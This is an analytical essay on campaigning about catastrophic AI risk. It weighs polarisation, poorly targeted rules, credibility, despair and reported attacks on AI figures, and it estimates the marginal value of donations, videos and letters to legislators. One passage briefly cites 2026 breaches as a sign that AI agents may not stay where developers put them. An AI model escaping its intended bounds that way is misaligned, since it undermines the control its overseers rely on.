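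Conservatives also helped bring about one of the clearest successes. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht attributes this largely to popular opposition on the right, voiced by Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. A year later, the main federal safety bills still had sponsors from both parties, so the division among voters had not yet prevented cooperation in Congress.

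### Badly aimed rules

A worried public may ask for "regulation" without knowing which rules would help. Leicht thinks many policies would satisfy this demand while doing little about the most serious dangers. He also expects specific demands to go out of date. His examples are a pause at the level of GPT-4 and a threshold of about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training a model. As training methods improve, developers can reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually misses systems it was meant to cover.

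Rules can also shift the danger elsewhere. Leicht points out that campaigners might celebrate when companies stop releasing their most advanced models, even though the companies could keep using them internally, where outsiders see less. Elmore acknowledges a similar problem with the pause she supports. In a hypothetical example, governments cap the computing power used for training for three years, while researchers double the efficiency of their methods every year. When the cap ends, the same machines can do the equivalent of eight times as much training, and the first large run could produce a sudden jump in ability. Elmore thinks the time gained for safety research is worth this risk. A cap that rises on a fixed schedule would make the jump smaller.

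The history of nuclear power suggests that regulators, as well as fear, can do harm. A commenter at Roots of Progress, a newsletter on technological progress, praises the containment structures that protected people at Three Mile Island but criticises a licensing system with no incentive to weigh costs against benefits. In *The Siren Song of AI Safety*, Chen worries instead that rules made in the name of AI safety will be too easy on the industry, creating a bureaucracy of audits and evaluations that leaves companies free to keep extracting people's data.

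No rule passed in America by the end of 2026 was strict enough to test the fear of overregulation. There is better evidence of rules that fail to address catastrophic risk, since voters' most direct decisions about AI restricted where companies can put data centres.

### Lost credibility

About a fifth of the people who disagreed with the 2023 extinction statement told Rethink Priorities that AI was not a threat yet. One respondent who rejected the statement said they had written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". When Noah Wilson talked to friends and family for *Effective AI Outreach*, they likewise told him that people always expect catastrophe from new technology and that it never comes.

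False alarms can lead to deaths when people learn to ignore warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes in areas with different records of false alarms. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of warnings that were false raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent. The comparison with AI risk is imperfect because residents of those areas had many warnings to judge by, while a forecast of human extinction concerns a single event.

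When a year passes without a catastrophe, how much credibility a speaker should lose depends on what they said. The year is almost no evidence against someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent within a decade. A prediction with a date puts the speaker's credibility at much greater risk. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, quotes a documentary trailer in which an interviewee mentions knowing people working on AI risk "who don't expect their children to make it to high school". If those children do reach high school, listeners may stop believing more careful forecasters too, which is a version of the unilateralist's curse.

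A successful warning can look like a false alarm. Programmers spent years fixing software that would have misread the year 2000, and when little broke on 1 January, many people concluded that the danger had never existed. If AI safeguards work, the people who asked for them may also seem to have raised a false alarm.

So far, events have probably helped people who warn about AI risk more than the passage of time without a catastrophe has hurt them. In Engagious's focus groups, for example, participants found catastrophe more plausible after hearing about the Hugging Face breach. That advantage will fade if years pass without a similar event.

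### Despair

On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky published a post proposing that MIRI's new aim be to help humanity "die with dignity". Many readers took it seriously. Elmore recalls burnout and resignation among AI safety researchers afterwards. She suggested that public advocacy could raise morale by giving people something new to try.

There is little systematic evidence on despair about AI, but climate change provides a rough comparison. A 2021 survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, led by the psychotherapist Caroline Hickman, found that 56 per cent agreed that humanity is doomed, and more than 45 per cent said their feelings about the climate affected their daily lives. The survey can't show how much of this came from campaigns rather than floods, fires or an anxious temperament, or whether these people gave up. Viewers of *The Day After* became less confident that their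 actions could help, yet more of them intended to act.

Distress is a harm even if it never reduces anyone's activism. A campaigner who frightens a teenager and gives her nothing useful to do makes her life worse for no benefit. If an adult in a position to act loses a week of sleep and then persuades a minister, the distress may be justified.

### Violence

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and set a gate alight. Authorities accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of the attack, and say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. His writings warned of "impending extinction", according to court filings described in the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). Prosecutors also say he carried a list of AI executives' names and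 addresses.

The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's CEO pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson. His lawyer said that he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI and was suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The defendant had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's online forum. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute condemned the attack. Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* noted that nobody knew what had prompted a move from online discussion to violence.

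Four days earlier, an unknown gunman had fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep. The gunman left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Gibson had supported a $500 million data centre in his district.

In *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, McCabe (2026) examined both attacks for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. He counts them as terrorism but found no link between them and no coordinated campaign, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026). Nobody died in either attack. Threats have been much more common than attacks. A CNN review of more than 100 police reports found dozens of threats over data centres, including hoax bomb notes, according to World Journal's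 *反對數據中心抗議行動升溫 暴力恐嚇與官員死亡威脅頻傳*.

Abrams, who studies extremism, argues that people who expect an apocalypse tolerate more risk and may feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. She criticises technology executives and asks them to be open about risks while avoiding "doomerism". But she also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans believed they were living in the end times. Almost none of them became violent, so the belief alone can't be the main factor in whether someone turns violent. Her other example is the Zizians, a small group with apocalyptic views about AI that has been linked to six deaths. The dead include a landlord and a US Border Patrol agent but no AI developer, so the case is poor evidence that warnings lead to attacks on the industry.

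A warning that reaches a huge audience can lead to violence even if nearly all the listeners are peaceful. To use invented numbers, if one listener in 50 million would try to kill somebody after hearing that AI will end humanity, a message that convinces 100 million people would produce two attacks. Speakers can lower this risk by avoiding language that seems to permit violence. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, about two weeks after hiring him, when recordings surfaced of him calling it a "proper reaction" to burn the AI laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the laboratories.

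Gibson's attacker apparently cared about a data centre, so silence about extinction would not have protected Gibson. The Soufan Center (2026), which studies security threats, finds that much anti-AI commentary concerns wealth, jobs, electricity bills and officials who seem not to care. Campaigners who switch from extinction to these subjects therefore don't avoid the risk of violence. McCabe thinks people become more likely to accept violence when they conclude that protests and elections achieve nothing. If he is right, an organised peaceful movement could reduce the danger by giving them another way to act, though the man accused in San Francisco apparently already had a peaceful way to act.

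### When persuasion itself is the harm

Someone who fears an AI catastrophe and wants to prevent it could raise all the objections so far. People who think the risk is negligible have a more basic objection. In their view, a campaign does the most damage when it avoids violence, wins over both parties and gets exactly the law it wants.

A simple calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how much depends on the size of the risk. Suppose that strict rules would cost each person $1,000 in slower growth and later medical treatments, and would cut the chance of a fatal AI catastrophe by a tenth. Each person values avoiding it at $10 million. If the chance is p, the benefit per person is

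0.1 × p × $10,000,000 = $1,000,000 × p

and the rules break even when p is one in a thousand. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent expects a benefit of $100,000 for a cost of $1,000. Someone who puts it at one in 100,000 expects a benefit of $10 for the same cost, and will see every new convert as a step towards a bad law.

Some sceptics also expect the remedies for AI risk to create new dangers. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did, and that society can adapt. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few approved developers, because that would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those few getting safety right. They prefer resilience, meaning better defences against attacks and accidents, whoever causes them.

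The 2026 breaches make it harder to claim that AI agents will stay where their developers put them. They don't settle the disagreement between campaigners and sceptics, because a break-in at a software company is very far from human extinction. Stronger computer security would help against the next breach whichever side is right, so both could support it, but they would not agree on a ban.

### A mass movement or quiet work with officials

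People who agree that the risk is serious still disagree about whether to involve the public. Elmore argued in 2023 that the AI safety field had concentrated almost entirely on the "inside game" of research, advice and jobs at AI companies, and she wanted more of the "outside game" of protests and public pressure. She drew on her experience in animal welfare, where meat companies negotiate with moderate groups partly because they fear more radical ones. She thought the public only had to make clear what the law should achieve, without writing it, and that a demand to pause AI was simple enough to stay intact in politics. She predicted that if campaigners stayed away, the companies would control the public debate, and people would come to depend on AI before anyone tried to stop it.

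PauseAI follows this approach most closely. ControlAI combines the two, since it briefs legislators individually and also pays for videos that reach millions.

Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued against a popular movement on AI risk in September 2025. He thinks arguments about loss of control can't keep a large movement united, so organisers would have to recruit people angry about jobs, the environment or technology companies, and those people would eventually set the agenda. He also thinks that because nobody can observe whether the risk of extinction has fallen, the movement would have no agreed way to tell that its demands were outdated.

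Leicht also fears losing existing support. A senator who receives 5,000 calls cares less about the callers' votes than about the wider public mood the calls seem to reveal. If opponents can show that a well-funded group organised the calls, she may ignore both the calls and the mood. Experts would suffer by association, as they did after the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive and donor to AI safety. Leicht accepts that radical groups can benefit moderate ones, but only if the public can tell them apart, and he doubts it could if they shared donors.

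Others prefer quiet work because it is faster and because officials sometimes deal with remote risks that few voters think about, such as asteroids. But no industry profits from asteroids, so the officials who track them face no industry lobby. Quiet work on AI has also proved easy to undo or ignore. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. In Britain, 89 per cent of people want an independent AI regulator with real enforcement powers, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, and ControlAI has won over many legislators, yet the government has introduced no bill on frontier AI.

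Neither side's predictions have been fully tested, because no mass movement about catastrophic AI risk existed by the end of 2026, but some of them can be compared with events.

| Prediction | Made by | Record up to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will become partisan whether or not campaigners speak up | Elmore | Supported. Voters diverged by party without a mass movement |
| Companies will concede little without outside pressure | Elmore | Mixed. They paused training and promised to admit evaluators, but mostly after incidents and warnings from inside the industry |
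| Other grievances will take over the cause | Leicht | Partly supported. Data centres became the main public fight, though AI safety groups did not start it |
| Officials will dismiss organised support as artificial | Leicht | Little sign. Andreessen makes the charge, but politicians have courted opponents of data centres |
| Radicals will discredit experts | Leicht | Little sign. Two months after the attack on Altman's home, members of both parties published a draft safety law |

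The third prediction matters most for what campaigners do next. Leicht would support narrow groups with a clear constituency rather than try to use the broad anger. One such group is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child abuse. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that organised constituencies will shape the result. Most of the people who filled council meetings in 2026 came because of electricity, water and noise. If McCoy is right, anyone who wants a law against loss of control has to persuade these people to ask for that too. Leicht's prediction implies that a campaigner who tries this will end up campaigning about electricity instead.

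## What one more voice or dollar adds

The marginal effect of a donor's $10,000 or a volunteer's free evening is what that contribution would change, given what everyone else is already doing. This is the effect that matters to an individual contributor, who can't decide alone whether AI safety becomes a mass movement. Most published figures instead give the average effect, which is a campaign's total result divided by its total cost.

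An extra dollar can buy much more or less attention than the average dollar. Suppose a group spends $100,000 on a video that people watch for 15 million minutes, an average of 150 minutes per dollar. Once the video is finished, the group spends any extra money on promotion. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, estimate that a dollar of YouTube promotion buys about 8 minutes, so a donor who relied on the average would expect almost twenty times too much. The average can also be too low. If the group is $5,000 short of finishing the video, a donor who gives that amount adds all 15 million minutes.

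ControlAI's own estimates show the same difference. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour give the group about a 10 per cent chance of achieving an international ban on superintelligence with $50 million a year, and about 30 per cent with $500 million. If the chance is near zero without the group, the first 10 percentage points cost about $5 million a year each, and the next 20 cost about $22.5 million each. A commenter on *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* pointed to a footnote saying that the probabilities come mostly from gut feeling, so they mainly show how confident the fundraisers are.

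### What the published estimates measure

Abramovitch and Chen wanted to compare AI safety projects the way GiveWell, a charity evaluator, compares projects in global health. They started with YouTube channels because view counts are public. Their unit of attention is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Three factors adjust the value of each minute watched. Qa measures how much the audience matters, with a random person counting as 1. Qf measures how well a minute conveys an important message, compared with a minute from Robert Miles, who has made AI safety videos for about ten years. Qm measures how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear, on a scale from −1 to 1. Good channels produced 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. A Super Bowl advertisement buys about 8 unadjusted minutes per dollar, and paying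 people the world's average wage to watch would buy 10.

The weights are personal judgements, and they can matter more than the data. Abramovitch and Chen expect Qa to fall between 0.1 and 100. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that also makes videos about AI, values an hour of video at between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. The data are disputed too. One channel's owner recalculated his score with his own costs and viewing times and got 389, where Abramovitch and Chen had listed 18. The disagreement was partly about whether his unpaid weeks of work counted as a cost. The unit measures only attention, so it doesn't show whether viewers changed their minds or did anything.

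*Do protests work?* (Dickens, 2025) estimates how protests affect votes. It combines two studies that used weather to estimate this effect, one of the Tea Party rallies and one of the 2017 Women's March, because only these two had usable figures per protester. Together they imply that if another 1 per cent of the population marches, the favoured side's vote share rises by about 12 percentage points. When Dickens added hypothetical studies that found no effect, to allow for unpublished ones, the estimate fell to 6.4 points and could have been due to chance.

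These studies compare larger and smaller rallies within the same movement, so they come closer than most estimates to measuring a marginal effect. But both movements were nationwide and already popular. The Tea Party gained about 13 votes per protester, and the Women's March gained about 3. Neither figure shows whether extra votes would change a law. Dickens discloses that he has donated to PauseAI US and would prefer that protests work. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals* finds that animal advocacy protests have mixed results and often worsen public attitudes in the short term.

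Dickens's *Writing Your Representatives* (2025) gives the most explicit estimate for policy. He took the effects found in the New Hampshire and Michigan field experiments, reduced them to be cautious, and used congressional records to estimate how often a small shift in votes would have reversed a result. He estimates that changing one result takes 17,000 messages in a legislature like Michigan's (90 per cent interval 6,200 to 130,000) and 2.2 million in Congress (810,000 to 17 million). Counting the writers' time, the cost is about $26 a message, or $440,000 for Michigan and $58 million for Congress.

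No experiment on Congress supports the federal figure. Dickens scaled up the state figure by population and doubled it, because Congress probably hears more from the public per person. His model also covers only votes that take place, and members of Congress left to campaign in 2026 without voting on the main AI bills.

#### Messages and meetings

Advocacy groups publish message counts more readily than costs. ControlAI reports helping people send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials. Andrea Miotti's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026) gives an earlier count of 160,000 messages from 30,000 people, or about five each. PauseAI US reports over 5,000 calls and emails and 194 meetings with lawmakers, and *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* puts the group's yearly budget at $440,000. Dividing that budget by the number of calls and emails gives a crude estimate of $88 each, since the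 count is a running total and the budget also pays for protests and meetings.

In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza (2026) credits more than 10,000 emails from constituents with persuading 5 to 10 of the 125 British parliamentarians who signed ControlAI's statement, or about one signature per 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Nearly half of the parliamentarians who met ControlAI's staff signed, so one meeting produced about as many signatures as 500 to 1,000 emails.

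Politicians who agree to a meeting are probably easier to persuade than the rest, so this ratio likely overstates the effect of meetings. Dickens also cites four experiments in which professional lobbyists met American state legislators once or twice and had no significant effect on their positions. Signatures don't measure influence on ministers. The AI industry had at least 530 documented meetings with ministers over roughly the same period, while ControlAI had about one. lgonza belongs to a volunteer group that collaborates with ControlAI.

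### A $10,000 donation, step by step

Suppose a donor gives $10,000 to a group that makes videos about catastrophic AI risk. How much does this raise the chance that Congress decides one vote on AI differently? Each "high" value below is the one more favourable to the donation. For the cost of attention, the low value is the price of promotion, and the high value is the average of 120 viewer-minutes per dollar that Mox quotes in an advertisement for its video makers' fellowship.

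| Step | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes watched per dollar | 8 | 120 | Abramovitch and Chen; Mox |
| People reached, at five minutes each | 16,000 | 240,000 | The five minutes are a guess |
| Share persuaded | 5% | 40% | AI Impacts, increases minus decreases; Existential Risk Observatory, increases only |
| Share of these still persuaded after a month | 36% | 50% | British chatbot study; Observatory's assumption |
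| Share of these who write to Congress because of the video | 0.1% | 5% | Guess |
| Messages sent, at five per writer | 1.4 | 12,000 | ControlAI's average |
| Messages needed to change one result | 17 million | 810,000 | Ends of Dickens's interval |
| Chance that the donation changes the result | 1 in 12 million | 1 in 68 | All steps combined |

The high estimate is about 175,000 times the low one. The steps are unlikely to all lie at the same end of their ranges, and taking the geometric midpoint of each range gives about 1 in 28,000. At that rate, changing one result would cost $280 million, about five times Dickens's $58 million estimate for letters. But his figure is mostly the value of volunteers' time, which a donor can't simply buy.

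The result depends most on the share of persuaded viewers who write to Congress. The high value for this share is 50 times the low one, and both are guesses. If the share drops to 0.1 per cent while every other step stays at its high value, the chance falls from 1 in 68 to about 1 in 3,400. The number of messages needed matters next most, with a 21-fold range, while the two values for how long persuasion lasts differ by a factor of only 1.4. A group could measure the share who write by promoting a video in randomly chosen congressional districts and comparing how many people in each district use the group's tools to write to Congress.

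The calculation leaves out viewers who vote differently, talk to friends or take up safety research, as well as opponents whom the video provokes.

A changed vote makes people safer only if the resulting law reduces the risk. With the invented values used earlier (300 million people who each value avoiding catastrophe at $10 million), even the low result justifies spending $10,000 if the law would cut the probability of catastrophe by at least 1 in 25,000. For someone who thinks the risk is high, almost any effort that is more likely to help than to harm would pass this test, so passing it is a poor reason to choose one donation over another. A sceptic who puts the entire risk at 1 in 100,000 would think no law could cut it by 1 in 25,000.

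### Whether returns fall or rise

By September 2026, most Americans were telling pollsters that they had followed news of the industry's warnings. A video that only tells people about the danger therefore probably changes fewer minds than it would have in 2022. At the Harvard event, the average rise among listeners who had already heard a great deal about the subject was a quarter of the rise among those who had heard a little. If other audiences respond the same way, a campaign gains much less from each well-informed viewer than from each viewer who has heard a little.

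Repetition could still help with later steps. Miotti and colleagues think the average person needs to see a message at least 7 to 10 times to remember it. They also think that even after dozens of views, one more makes a person slightly more likely to bring it up in conversation or vote on it. They expect $50 million a year to pay for about 2 billion ad views, among other things. If all of these went to American adults, each would see about eight ads, barely enough to remember one message by the group's estimate. No one has tested whether the later views are worth their cost.

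Letters might have diminishing returns too. In the Michigan experiment, legislators who received 65 calls moved less than those who received 22 or 33, although the difference could be chance. Congress is probably far from that point on AI. If all of ControlAI's 195,000 messages had gone to the 535 members of Congress, each would have received about 365 in total. Dickens cites research in which members typically received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013, so 365 messages would be about two days' worth.

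Miotti and colleagues also argue that each legislator who publicly supports ControlAI makes it easier for others to do so, which would mean rising returns. In Britain, however, recruitment slowed from about eight supporters a month up to January 2026, when ControlAI had more than 110, to fewer than five a month from then until early May. The most willing politicians may have signed first, or the staff may have spent more time asking existing supporters for speeches and amendments.

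Returns most plausibly rise when a bill is close to a vote. Both letter experiments concerned specific bills, and a message can reverse a result only if the result is in doubt. Since Democrats will need some Republican votes in the new Senate, a letter to a Republican who is undecided about a safety bill is worth far more than one to a senator who already sponsors it. Campaigners who build a list of willing writers now could get more from it by holding the letters until a committee is settling the text or a vote is near.

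Some legislators also need a minimum of public support before they can act. PauseAI says a member of the European Parliament told the group she agreed with it but could not act without public support. Letters to someone in her position may achieve little until enough people have written, and the writers can't know how many more letters are needed.

### People with special standing

Several rows of the table may not apply to an employee of an AI company, because journalists may report her warning without anyone paying for views, and legislators may ask to meet her. If half of the 69 per cent of Americans who said they followed September's warnings actually followed them, the audience was about 90 million adults. If one researcher's resignation accounted for 1 per cent of that audience, which is a guess, he reached 900,000 people, nearly four times the high estimate for the $10,000 video.

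Employees can also pressure their company's leaders, as OpenAI's staff did over Greg Brockman's second $25 million donation. If 500 of them had objected (a hypothetical number), that would average $50,000 of withheld campaign money per person. But one more objection could have made no difference or, if Brockman was wavering, stopped the whole $25 million.

Few insiders use this standing in public. Miotti and colleagues say many researchers at AI companies worry privately about extinction but don't say so publicly, and they blame experts' silence for the lack of progress towards an international agreement. They also report that legislators are unimpressed by someone who once signed a statement and said little afterwards. If Miotti and colleagues are right, an engineer who has already signed a letter could add more by repeating her concerns to officials than an outsider could by signing the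 same letter.

An insider who speaks out may lose her job, and if she leaves, she can no longer influence decisions from inside. The tenth resignation will probably get less coverage than the first, though it may still encourage colleagues who were waiting for others to speak. An insider's mistakes also do more damage than an outsider's, because listeners assume she has seen the evidence.

People can also gain some standing through persistence. ControlAI's only employee in Canada started with no policy experience. In about half a year he briefed 89 lawmakers, and the Canadian Parliament later held several hearings on the risks of AI.
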